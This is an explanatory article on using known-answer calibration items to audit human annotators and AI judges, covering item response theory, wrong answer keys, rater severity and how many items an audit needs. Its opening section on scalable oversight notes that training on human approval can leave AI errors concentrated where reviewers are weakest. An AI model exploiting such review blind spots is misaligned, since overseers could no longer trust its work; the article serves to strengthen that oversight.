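# Choosing and Maintaining Known-Answer Items for Auditing AI and Human Judgements

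## What calibration items are for

A calibration item is a task whose correct answer the auditor already knows, slipped in among ordinary tasks to check the worker. Annotation firms, which hire people to label data for AI developers, call such items gold questions or test questions. The worker may be a human annotator, an AI model, or an AI judge, which is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other systems. Educational testing, which supplies most of the theory, calls all of them respondents.

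A reviewer who must vouch for 20,000 judgements and takes ten minutes to verify each one faces more than 3,000 hours of work. Checking a random 200 takes about 33 hours, which is feasible, but the reviewer has to work out 200 right answers from scratch and then do the same for next month's batch. With calibration items, the reviewer works out the answers once, carefully, and can then score any number of respondents against them. But the audit then depends on a fairly small set of recorded answers being right and staying secret.

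### Why overseers need testing

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work is hard for the supervisor to check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, frame it as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. Researchers have proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, splitting a large question into pieces that a person can handle, and using a weaker but trusted model to monitor a stronger one. Each scheme ends with a verdict from a person or a model, and that verdict is only as reliable as whoever gives it. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from Singapore's AI safety institute, identifies a core gap in this work, which is that nobody has verified that the overseeing AI systems are themselves aligned, meaning that they behave as intended.

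Human overseers need checking too. Zhang and colleagues design a protocol in which a person questions an AI system about a claim, and they prove an upper bound on the probability that the person ever accepts a false claim. The proof allows for people who make mistakes even on checks spelled out for them, but whoever applies the protocol has to supply the rate of those mistakes.

The share of errors that reviewers miss can be large. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) showed 12 experienced teachers an AI judge's scores for 12 teaching videos, on a scale from 1 to 5, after secretly replacing some with wrong scores at least two points from the judge's own. The teachers had been warned that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They objected to the 26 planted errors that survived screening 44% of the time, and to 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught bigger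 errors more often, with a catch rate of 29% for a gap of two points, 41% for three and 55% for four, the widest gap the scale allows. The study is small, and a single researcher settled the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. Still, without planted errors it could not have measured how often the teachers caught wrong scores.

Such a figure may also overstate how well the overseer catches errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers research tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training an AI system on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest. If that is right, an overseer will tend to catch a larger share of the errors that a person thought of planting than of the errors that matter.

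### Four uses

Auditors use calibration items to screen respondents, estimate their error rates, correct a total and detect change. A set of items that suits one purpose can be quite wrong for another.

Screening is the most common use. At Appen, a large annotation firm, contributors first take a quiz made up entirely of test questions. They then work through pages of 5 to 10 rows, each with one hidden test question, according to Appen's *Quality Management*. If a contributor's accuracy falls below a minimum set by the job's owner, Appen removes that person from the job and disregards all of their answers. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 test questions per job. Contributors see each question only once and have to stop when the questions run out, so 100 test questions at ten rows a page allow one person roughly 1,000 rows at most. The guide also recommends a balance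 of answers (as many "yes" as "no") and test questions that look just like ordinary rows. If too many people miss or contest the test questions, the platform pauses the job so that the owner can review them. Smaller projects do much the same by hand. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), which describes a collection of emotional speech, placed two gold recordings at random in each annotator's set of tasks.

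*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether disguising the checks matters, using 90 annotators who were choosing the better of two AI responses. Some were given undisguised checks such as "Please select the first option". Others were given real comparisons on which a reward model, an AI model trained to predict human preferences, was most certain of the answer. The difference in accuracy on the rest of the work between annotators who got every check right and those who missed at least one was larger when the checks were real comparisons. This is partly to be expected, since a real comparison draws on the same skill as the job, while an instruction only tests whether somebody is reading. But that skill is what an auditor screening annotators wants to measure.

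Items that work well for screening annotators can give a badly wrong estimate of their error rate. Liu and colleagues pick the most certain cases, and Appen advises job owners to skip rows that are subjective or too difficult. Suppose an annotator errs on 2% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, and that three cases in ten are hard. The true error rate is 10.4%, but a set of easy gold questions would give an estimate near 2%. An accurate estimate requires items that resemble the ordinary work in difficulty as well as appearance, including its awkward cases.

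Calibration also requires both sound and faulty work, because a respondent can reject the first or accept the second. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI system that judged whether points raised in peer reviews of scientific papers were correct. On a calibration set of 908 such points labelled by experts, it rejected 41 that the experts had accepted and accepted 13 that they had rejected. A single accuracy figure would hide that lean towards rejection. Some tests measure only one kind of error. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst 30, but Litvak did not count false alarms, so a tool that objected to every sentence would appear perfect by catching all 100.

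With both error rates in hand, an auditor can correct a total. Say an AI judge passes a share p of a system's outputs. Let q1 be its sensitivity, the share of good outputs that it passes, and q0 its specificity, the share of bad outputs that it fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share of good outputs = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

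If the judge passes 62% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the corrected share is 0.42 / 0.70, or 60%. The smaller the denominator, the less reliable the result. For this judge, an error of one percentage point in the measured pass rate moves the corrected share by about 1.4 points. For a poor judge with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the denominator is 0.1 and the same error moves the corrected share by 10 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability.

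*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard set-up for such corrections, in which the calibration cases are selected at random from the same pool as the unchecked ones. A hand-picked set of clean, instructive cases does not meet that condition. Whether an auditor can reuse a calibration set depends on the correction method. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the Rogan–Gladen correction can in principle carry over from one evaluated model to another if the judge's error rates are the same for both. PPI++ needs fresh calibration data for each model because it uses that model's own responses.

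The fourth use is noticing change. For this, the auditor gives the same unchanged items at different dates instead of drawing a fresh random sample. It helps to know first how much a respondent's answers vary when nothing important has changed. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) introduced typos, line breaks and synonyms into the instructions of seven AI judges to see whether the judges' measurements held steady. They require this stability before anyone compares a judge with humans, because agreement between two sets of scores does not show that the judge is dependable.

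### A model of items and respondents

If two annotators each get eight out of ten, but one had easy items and the other had hard ones, their equal scores are little evidence of equal ability. Federiakin (2025) raises this problem with AI leaderboards in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, because plain averaging treats all items as interchangeable. Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for human exams, drops that assumption. It gives each respondent a position on an ability scale, written θ (theta), and gives each item a curve that links ability to the chance of success. By convention, θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so most respondents fall between −2 and 2.

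The common curves are all versions of one formula:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that the respondent gives the answer in the answer key, which is usually but not necessarily the right answer. The letters a, b, c and d are the item's parameters, and the versions differ in how many of them may vary from item to item.

In the one-parameter, or Rasch, model, only the difficulty b varies, with a fixed at 1, c at 0 and d at 1. A respondent whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of success. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), which fits curves from this family to AI benchmarks, gives a complex coding task a difficulty of 1.73 and a simple factual-recall question a difficulty of −2.15. For AI judges and human raters, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes a useful extension that adds a term for the rater's severity, so that a harsh marker does not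 make the work look worse than it is.

The two-parameter model lets the discrimination a vary between items, where a sets how steeply the curve rises near b. An item with high discrimination separates careful annotators, who nearly always succeed on it, from careless ones, who nearly always fail. When a is close to zero, perhaps because the item's wording is muddled, both groups do about equally well and the auditor learns almost nothing from the item.

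The third parameter, c, is a floor on the probability of matching the key. An AI judge that chooses at random between two answers will match the key half the time, so c is about 0.5. It can be lower if a wrong answer is tempting, and it can also be well above chance. *Lost in Benchmarks?* reports a multiple-choice item with a floor of 0.75 whose content is available online, and suggests that models may have seen it in training. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) finds the same kind of floor whenever people may use AI in a test, which is relevant to audits of annotators who have access to a chatbot.

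The fourth parameter, d, is a ceiling. Able people occasionally slip, which keeps d slightly below 1, but a value far below 1 is more worrying. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) treat AI judges, reward models and other AI models as the respondents, so d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model agrees with the key. They give three possible explanations for a low value: the key is wrong, the item has no single best answer, or the item is too hard for even the strongest models tested.

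In one example item, with b = 1 and a = 1.5, an AI judge has to choose between two answers (c = 0.5), and even excellent judges miss one time in twenty (d = 0.95). For a strong judge at θ = 3, a(θ − b) is 3 and the fraction 1 / (1 + exp(−3)) is 0.953, so the chance of success is 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.953, or 92.9%. The table shows the same item under each version of the curve.

| Curve | Parameters | θ = −1 | θ = 1 | θ = 3 |
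|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | b = 1 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| Two-parameter | b = 1, a = 1.5 | 4.7% | 50.0% | 95.3% |
| Three-parameter | as above, c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 75.0% | 97.6% |
| Four-parameter | as above, d = 0.95 | 52.1% | 72.5% | 92.9% |

The guessing floor causes most of the loss in an item's ability to separate weak judges from strong ones. Without it, the weak and strong judges' scores differ by 91 percentage points. With both the floor and the ceiling, they differ by 41, and the weak judge scores about as well as it would by guessing. Each response then narrows the estimate of ability much less, or in psychometric terms, the item carries less information. An auditor can remove most of the floor by asking the judge to locate an error instead of choosing between two answers.

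The model rests on two assumptions that do not fit AI respondents well. One is that, once ability is accounted for, success on one item does not affect success on another. The other is that a single number describes the respondent's ability. Land and Bikel found that reward models did better than their average on benchmarks of human preference and worse on factual questions, by a modest but consistent margin. An ability estimate from one kind of work is therefore an unreliable guide to ability in another.

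### Anchor items and their troubles

The ability scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every respondent's ability and every item's difficulty leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. So if an AI judge scored 80% on last year's items and its successor scores 88% on this year's, we can't tell from those scores alone whether the successor is better or the new items are easier. Examiners have long faced this problem, because they need new questions every year but want grades to stay comparable. They solve it by reusing some questions unchanged, which are called anchor items. If both judges get 70% of the anchors right, the new items were probably easier. If the successor does much better on the anchors too, it has probably improved. Examiners then use the anchors to place both sets of results on one scale, which is called linking.

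This works only under three conditions, each difficult to maintain: the anchors must have trustworthy answers, be new to respondents, and remain as hard as they used to be.

Auditors most want difficult items, because that is where the overseer's weak spots lie, but experts tend to disagree about the answers to these items. Even planting an error oneself does not guarantee a reliable answer key. Dong and colleagues began with 34 altered scores and dropped eight, either because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video.

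Known-answer items become easier to recognize as they are used. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that when a pool of gold questions is small, the questions repeat and workers flag them. Appen shows contributors a written explanation when they miss a test question, which trains them but also reveals which row was the test. AI models can also encounter used items in their training data.

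Finally, an item's correct answer or difficulty can change even when its wording doesn't. A new release of a software library can change the correct answer to a question about it. A reasoning puzzle that was hard for every model two years ago may now be routine, while the items around it have kept their relative difficulty. An auditor who assumes that such an anchor item is stable will mistake the change in the item for a change in the respondent.

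## What theory says about item difficulty and doubtful answer keys

An auditor who wants difficult items often has to accept some doubt about their answer keys. Item response theory measures the effects of both difficulty and doubt as item information, so the auditor can calculate how much doubt to accept for a harder item. The result depends heavily on the answer format and on whether the auditor knows how many keys are wrong.

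### Item information

Say an AI judge of ability θ passes an item with probability P. How much one response narrows the estimate of θ depends partly on the slope of the item's curve at θ, since on a flat stretch a better judge would hardly do any better. It also depends on luck, because the judge sometimes fails items that it usually passes. For a pass/fail response, the variance due to luck is P(1 − P). Fisher information, the standard measure, is the squared slope divided by that variance:

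I(θ) = (dP/dθ)² / [P(1 − P)]

In the two-parameter model the slope is aP(1 − P), so most of the expression cancels:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

This is largest when P is one half, which happens when the item's difficulty b equals the respondent's ability. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues explain in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* that the best item is the one whose outcome is hardest to predict. If a judge passes an item 95% of the time, we learn little from another pass.

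Information adds up across items as long as success on one doesn't affect success on another, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. The table shows how quickly an item's information falls as its difficulty moves above or below the respondent's ability.

| Distance between ability and difficulty | Information, a = 1 | Information, a = 2 |
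|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

With a = 1, one matched item gives about as much information as 2.4 items that are two units off. A more discriminating item gives much more information when it matches, but less than the a = 1 item when it is two units off, because its steep curve has already flattened out. Veerkamp and Berger note in *Optimal Item Discrimination and Maximum Information for Logistic IRT Models* that the items with the highest discrimination do not necessarily give the most information. An auditor who picks the most discriminating items from a bank may get a set that works well for one level of ability and badly for the rest.

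Guessing shifts the best difficulty slightly. Frederic Lord worked out where information peaks when the curve has a floor, and *A Note on the Item Information Function of the Four-Parameter Logistic Model* (Magis, 2013) extended the result to curves that also have a ceiling. For a judge choosing between two answers (c = 0.5, a = 1), information peaks when the judge's ability is about half a unit above the item's difficulty, where the judge is right 81% of the time. The best two-choice items are therefore slightly easy for the judge. Even these give only 0.09 units of information, about a third of what a matched item gives without guessing.

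Many existing items are far too easy for strong models. In the 11 benchmarks that *Lost in Benchmarks?* analysed, item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the abilities of top models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3, were well above 3.0. Matching items to a respondent's ability also requires a rough estimate of that ability before the audit begins. When Rodriguez and colleagues chose items by how informative they were, the method did poorly at first, probably because the early ability estimates were unstable.

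### The price of a doubtful key

Now let the key be wrong with probability e. On a yes/no item, a wrong key reverses the scoring, so a right answer disagrees with the key and a wrong answer agrees with it. The auditor sees agreement with the key instead of correctness, and the probability of agreement is

P* = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

The second form shows what has happened to the curve. It now runs from e up to 1 − e, and its slope is everywhere 1 − 2e times what it was. Substituting the new slope and the new variance into the definition of information gives

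I* = (1 − 2e)²(dP/dθ)² / [P*(1 − P*)]

The four-parameter formula in *Lost in Benchmarks?* gives the same result with a floor of e and a ceiling of 1 − e. When difficulty matches ability exactly, P and P* are both one half, so the variance is unchanged and the information is multiplied by (1 − 2e)². Key error rates of 5%, 10% and 20% leave 81%, 64% and 36% of the information, and a rate of 50% leaves none. Above 50%, the curve slopes downwards, which is why Rodriguez and colleagues treat negative discrimination as a sign of a bad key.

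The following comparison of easy and matched items is an original calculation from these formulas, not a published result. It assumes a = 1 and compares a matched item with one that is two units too easy, which the respondent gets right 88% of the time.

| Key error rate | Matched item | Item two units too easy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.250 | 0.105 |
| 5% | 0.203 | 0.067 |
| 10% | 0.160 | 0.045 |
| 20% | 0.090 | 0.020 |

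Even if the easy item's key is certain, the matched item gives more information until the chance that its own key is wrong reaches about 18%. An auditor who replaces every item that has a 5% or 10% chance of a wrong key with a much easier one will usually lose information.

Easy items also lose more of their information when keys are wrong. At a 10% error rate, they lose 57%, while the matched item loses 36%. Almost all the information in an easy item comes from the rare failures. With 10% of keys wrong, the respondent disagrees with the key on about 19.5% of easy items, and the key is wrong in nearly half of those cases. Easy items are therefore worth using only if their keys are close to certain, but their keys are also the easiest to be sure of.

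The 18% break-even point depends on how easy the easy item is and whether the respondent can guess. It falls to about 6% if the item is only one unit too easy. It also falls on two-choice items, where the guessing floor is 0.5. An item two units too easy with a certain key then gives information of 0.049 and a matched item gives 0.083, so the matched item loses its advantage once the error rate of its key reaches about 9%. AI judges do a lot of two-choice work, so the 9% figure will often be the relevant one.

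Wrong keys do less damage when answers are open-ended. If there are so many possible wrong answers that a mistaken respondent almost never gives the same one as a mistaken key, agreement is (1 − e)P. A 10% error rate then leaves 82% of a matched item's information, and the break-even error rate against the item two units too easy rises to about 41%. Asking a judge to locate an error therefore limits the damage from wrong keys as well as the gain from guessing. These figures are too optimistic when a particular mistake is common, because whoever wrote the key may have made it too.

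### When the auditor does not know the error rate

These figures assume that the auditor knows e and allows for it when estimating ability. In practice, most people who score against a key treat it as correct. Suppose 10% of the keys are wrong and a respondent is right 95% of the time. The respondent will agree with the key on 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 of the items, or 86%. Adding items makes the auditor more confident in this wrong figure without correcting it. The standard error of the agreement rate falls from about 3.5 percentage points with 100 items to about a third of a point with 10,000, but the expected rate stays at 86%.

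In the econometrics paper *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, Meyer and Mittag call it a common misconception that errors in a measured outcome cause no bias. The claim is true for some continuous outcomes but not for yes/no ones. They start from a 1998 result by Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton that errors unrelated to the explanatory variables distort estimated effects in proportion to the sum of the two error rates. For a wrong key both rates are e, so the factor is again 1 − 2e. If e is 10%, two respondents who are right 95% and 90% of the time will appear four points apart instead of five.

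Key errors affect respondents much less evenly on the ability scale. When items are equally difficult, failing to correct for a 10% key error rate lowers the ability estimate by 0.2 units for a respondent who is right 70% of the time, 1.1 units for one who is right 95% of the time, and 2.5 units for one who is right 99% of the time. Estimates rise for respondents who are right less than half the time. The strongest respondents lose most because nearly all of their disagreements with the key come from errors in the key.

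Jian, Dai and Deng (2021), in *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, found a milder version of this pattern in simulations of careless slips, which lower the ceiling much as wrong keys do. They gave 45 items of widely varying difficulty to five simulated respondents, 5,000 times each. When 3% of right answers turned into wrong ones and the estimation did not allow for this, the weakest respondent's estimated ability was 0.06 units too low and the strongest's was 0.13 too low. An earlier model of carelessness by Schuster and Yuan has the same form as P*. Jian and colleagues object to it because it raises the success rate of anyone who is right less than half the time. That is odd for carelessness but correct for wrong keys, since a wrong answer can match a wrong key.

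If the auditor knows e, the Rogan–Gladen correction removes the bias, with 1 − e as both the sensitivity and the specificity. In the example, (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 recovers the 95%. But a poor guess at e makes the corrected figure wrong. Assuming 5% would give 90%, and assuming 15% would give an impossible 101%. Correcting for errors that don't exist can do as much harm as ignoring real ones. In Jian and colleagues' simulations, allowing for a 3% slip rate when nobody slipped made ability estimates 0.12 to 0.16 units too high. So an auditor who wants to use doubtful items should first have a sample of the keys checked carefully enough to estimate e.

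For very small error rates, the correction may not be worth making. Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, added a ceiling to the curves for four sets of exam data. The ceiling improved the fit for only two of the sets and generally left students' ability estimates unchanged. However, they tried ceilings of 0.98 and 0.99, while a 10% key error rate implies a ceiling of 0.90.

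### When errors depend on ability, or hit everyone at once

The calculation also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the respondent's ability. The best test of a similar assumption comes from automatic marking. *Joint Item Response Models for Manual and Automatic Scores* (Bengs, Brefeld and colleagues, 2025) treats human marks as the truth and studies a program that reproduces them imperfectly. If the human marks follow a two-parameter curve and the program's error rates are constant, the program's marks follow a four-parameter curve. The floor is the share of wrong answers that the program marks right, and the ceiling is one minus the share of right answers that it marks wrong. A yes/no item with a doubtful key is the special case in which both shares are e.

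They then checked whether error rates were constant across ability levels on eight reading items from the German part of PISA 2012, an international test of 15-year-olds. Each item had more than 4,000 responses, which two programs marked. The rate at which the programs accepted wrong answers varied with ability on seven of the eight items. The rate at which they rejected right answers varied with ability in four of the 16 combinations of item and program. On one item described in detail, the programs were more likely to accept wrong answers from more able students and less likely to reject their right ones. One plausible reason is that an able student's wrong answer looks more like a right one.

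In Bengs and colleagues' simulations, ignoring the program's errors shifted ability estimates by about 0.3 units on average when one kind of error was more common than the other. When the two were balanced, the average shift was close to zero. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, because strong respondents who are marked down and weak ones who are marked up can cancel out in the average. With few items, ability estimates had a smaller typical error when the program's mistakes were ignored than when they were modelled. In the PISA data, the choice of model hardly changed how students compared with one another. Estimates that different models produced from the same program's marks correlated at 0.96 or more. An auditor who only wants to rank respondents can therefore worry less about correcting for the program's mistakes than one who has to report an error rate.

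Wrong keys are worse than marking errors because a wrong key affects everyone who answers the item, while a marking program errs on only some of the responses. If each key has a 10% chance of being wrong, a set of 50 items will contain five wrong keys on average, and between three and seven in about three sets out of four. A flawless respondent would score from 86% to 94% on those sets. Testing more respondents on the same set does not reduce this uncertainty. The uncertainty largely cancels when an auditor compares two respondents of similar ability on the same items, but not when last year's judge took one set and this year's took another.

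Wrong keys can lower a model's score or, if the model tends to agree with them, raise it. Land and Bikel found that stronger models usually agree less with wrong keys, but one reward model agreed with 78% of the keys they had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers, possibly because it had been trained on those keys.

### Graded scores

Much of the work that auditors need to check has no simple right answer, and the respondent gives a score from 1 to 5 instead. The graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, handles this by treating a scale with five scores as four pass/fail questions: is the work worth at least a 2, at least a 3, and so on. Each question has its own threshold β, and they share one discrimination α:

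P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βk)))

The chance of a particular score is the difference between two neighbouring curves. With α = 1.5 and thresholds at −2, −1, 1 and 2, a piece of work at θ = 0 has an 82% chance of at least a 3 and an 18% chance of at least a 4, so its chance of getting exactly a 3 is about 64%.

A graded item is useful mainly because it stays informative over a wider range of ability. At θ = 0, this one gives about as much information as a pass/fail item with the same discrimination and a threshold at 0 (0.55 against 0.56). At θ = 2, it gives 0.63, while the pass/fail item gives only 0.10. If the rater uses all the scores, a graded scale therefore makes it less important to match difficulty to ability.

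Choi and colleagues fitted this model to seven AI judges, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their model, θ is the quality of the piece of work, and they treat each of the four wordings of the judge's instructions (the original and three altered versions) as an item with its own discrimination and thresholds. In an ordinary audit, the judge is the respondent, so θ is the judge's ability. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) takes this second approach, estimating the ability of AI graders and the difficulty of the student answers they mark.

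They set two requirements. First, the spread of estimated quality among pieces of work that get the same score should be nearly the same for all four wordings, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of no more than 0.10. Second, marginal reliability should be at least 0.70, meaning that at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality reflects real differences between pieces of work and the rest is estimation error.

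No judge met both requirements on every criterion. GPT-4o met both on three of the four criteria for summaries, with variation of 0.05 or 0.06, but its variation on the fourth, coherence, was 0.29. On six criteria for generated and edited images, none of the seven judges passed, and variation ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. Reliability on the images was still high, between 0.80 and 0.96, so an auditor who checked only reliability under one fixed prompt would have approved judges whose scoring changed with a few typos.

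Reliability was lowest, at 0.34 to 0.53, for a yes/no question about whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. When Choi and colleagues changed three other dialogue criteria from a three-point to a five-point scale, reliability rose to between 0.90 and 0.95, but a seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further. More detailed instructions mostly made the judges less sensitive to wording and did little to improve reliability. Low reliability and sensitivity to wording are separate faults with separate remedies, and a single agreement figure would not show which one a judge has.

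On summaries, the judges' estimates of quality rose with the human scores but on a different scale, so rescaling might fix much of the gap. On images, the estimates sometimes stayed flat or fell as human scores rose, and the correlations were close to zero. Rescaling won't help if a judge is measuring something different from what people are scoring.

The study covers scores on a scale but not choices between two answers, and it tests only small changes in wording. The variation figure for each judge is based on just four versions of the prompt, so a value of 0.12 is not much evidence that a judge is worse than one at 0.09. Neither requirement involves an answer key, so a judge could meet both and still be consistently wrong.

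Several yes/no questions of increasing strictness can serve as a graded scale. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to assess search results with five such questions, ranging from whether the document is on topic to whether it treats the topic in depth. The questions' fitted difficulties run from −2.57 to 4.12. For a document at θ = 0, the question about whether it directly answers the query has an information value of 0.29. The depth question has a value of 0.02 at that level and becomes useful only for excellent documents.

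Schmidt and colleagues used the answers to put the judge's rankings from different searches on one scale. This raised the correlation between a search's average score and its average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80. The 7,080 human grades came from 46 annotators who had not seen the AI's scores. They also checked that the five answers were nearly independent once the document's overall relevance was known, and found that the average correlation between answers fell from 0.60 to 0.12. Information from the answers can be added up only if they are independent in this way.

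### Severe raters

A Rasch model with a severity term separates a rater's strictness from the quality of the work. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied one to AI models that rate social media comments for hatefulness. For comment n, question i and rater j, the log odds of choosing rating k over the rating just below it are

log(pk / pk−1) = θn − δi − αj − τk

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme the question is, α is the rater's severity, and τ is the added difficulty of reaching that step of the scale. In this model, a more severe rater is less likely to give high ratings.

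The data come from 50,070 comments that 11,143 people rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. To place nine AI models on the human scale, Sachdeva and Boudol used 70 reference comments, each rated by more than 200 people. They fixed these comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from people and let only the models' severity and the steps vary. The reference comments thus served as calibration items whose key was a position on a scale.

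All nine models were less severe than the median human, so they flagged comments more readily. In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52 with a general capability index). An auditor who replaces an AI rater with a newer one may therefore see the number of flagged comments fall even though the comments haven't changed.

Subtracting a model's overall severity is not enough to make its ratings comparable with human ones, because severity also varied with the question. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, ratings differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. All nine models applied the general label "hate speech" more freely than expected, but they were generally stricter about dehumanization, violence and genocide, apparently because they read those questions more literally than people do. Severity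 also depended on the order of the questions. Reversing the order made the four least capable models significantly stricter. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up to the next rating were 1.84 times as high in the original order as in the reverse, a shift of 0.6 units on the scale, though the comments were the same.

The model also revealed a problem that agreement statistics missed. On a working scale, each step should be harder to reach than the one before. When Sachdeva and Boudol estimated the steps from AI ratings of 5,990 comments, the steps for dehumanization, violence and genocide were in no consistent order, which suggests that the middle ratings had no stable meaning. Yet the AI raters agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) of 0.76. For calibration items like these, merging ratings that raters can't tell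 apart would be safer than scoring answers against a five-point key.

This is a single case study of mostly English comments on a highly contentious subject, and each AI model rated each comment only once. The anchoring also assumes that the human scale is correct. If the people who set it were systematically too lenient towards some kinds of comment, their leniency would appear as a fault in the AI raters, and collecting more AI ratings would not reveal the mistake.

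## How many known-answer items and respondents an audit needs

An auditor can score a respondent more precisely when the respondent answers more calibration items, and can estimate an item's difficulty and discrimination more precisely when more respondents have answered it. Exams for people usually have many test takers and few questions, whereas AI evaluations tend to have thousands of items but only a few dozen models to answer them.

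### Items for scoring one respondent

If the auditor only wants to know how often a respondent is right, the standard error of the measured accuracy is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of items. For an annotator who is right 90% of the time, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points with 20 items, 3.0 with 100 and 1.5 with 400. Even a perfect score on a short test is weak evidence of high accuracy, because an annotator who errs on 14% of cases still has about a 5% chance of getting 20 out of 20.

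To place a respondent on the ability scale, an auditor needs 1/(I × SE²) items, where I is the information from each item and SE is the standard error the auditor will accept. For an SE of 0.3 and items that have a discrimination of 1 and match the respondent's ability, that is about 45 items. The number rises to about 70 if one answer key in ten is wrong, 105 if the items are two units too easy, or 125 if each item has only two possible answers.

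Ranking respondents takes fewer items when their abilities differ widely. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) studied AI coding agents on benchmarks of software tasks. When each task was chosen to match the agent's estimated ability so far, 25 tasks gave ability estimates that correlated at 0.98 with those from the full benchmark. But on one of these benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, the best agent solved 79% of the tasks and the worst solved less than 1%. A high correlation is easy to reach over such a wide range, and an auditor comparing two versions of the same judge would need many more items.

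Short tests are commonly used to pick good workers for annotation. In *Cheaper and Better*, Li and Liu (2015) simulated 31 workers who took a qualifying test of 3 to 45 control questions (another name for calibration items) and then answered 1,000 two-choice questions. The workers' combined answers became more accurate as the test got longer. Li and Liu also subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each worker's score. If a worker gets c out of n right, they estimate the variance of the measured accuracy as c(n − c)/(n²(n − 1)). A worker who scores 80% therefore has a standard error of 13 points on a 10-question test and 6 points on a 45-question test. With the penalty, they selected slightly fewer workers and got slightly better answers. However, the penalty is zero for a perfect score, which a worker who is right 80% of the time will get on a 10-question test about once in nine tries.

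### The square-root rule

Every known-answer item that an annotator answers takes the place of a real one. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) works out the best number of known-answer items, k, for a worker who can give ℓ answers in total. The workers estimate quantities such as prices, and several workers estimate each one. In the simplest version of the model, each answer is the true value plus the worker's bias plus random noise with variance σ².

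Their two-stage estimator first averages a worker's errors on the control items to estimate that worker's bias. It then subtracts the bias from the worker's other answers and averages the corrected answers to each question. The expected squared error is

(σ²/r)(1 + 1/k)

where r is the number of workers who answer each real question. More control items reduce 1/k, which is the error left over from estimating the biases. But they also reduce r, which is proportional to ℓ − k. The best k therefore minimises (1 + 1/k)/(ℓ − k). Setting the derivative to zero gives k² + 2k = ℓ, so k is roughly the square root of ℓ.

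For a worker who gives 400 answers, the exact optimum is 19 control items, and the rule of thumb gives 20. By the same formula, using 10 or 40 control items raises the expected squared error by only 2% or 3%, while using 100 raises it by 22%. Appen's format, with one hidden test question in every ten rows, would give this worker 40. If workers differ in how noisy they are as well as in their biases, the best k rises to about √(3ℓ). For 400 answers, the exact formula then gives 32.

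Liu, Steyvers and Ihler also studied a joint estimator, which scores workers partly by how well they agree with one another on the real questions. It needs only about ℓ/√N control items for N questions, so 4 would be enough for 400 answers if there were 10,000 questions and as many workers. The number stays this low only if the model of the workers' errors is right. When they simulated workers with personal biases and fitted a model that left the biases out, the joint estimator needed almost half of all answers to be on control items, and it still did worse than the two-stage estimator.

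The square-root rule closely matched the best number of control items in a real dataset where 386 people predicted the margins of 245 American football games. In a second dataset, 155 students guessed the prices of 80 household items. The best number there was higher than the rule predicts, but following the rule reduced accuracy only slightly. All the students tended to guess too low. Comparing workers' answers with each other can't reveal a bias that they all share, so an audit needs at least a few known answers however many workers it has.

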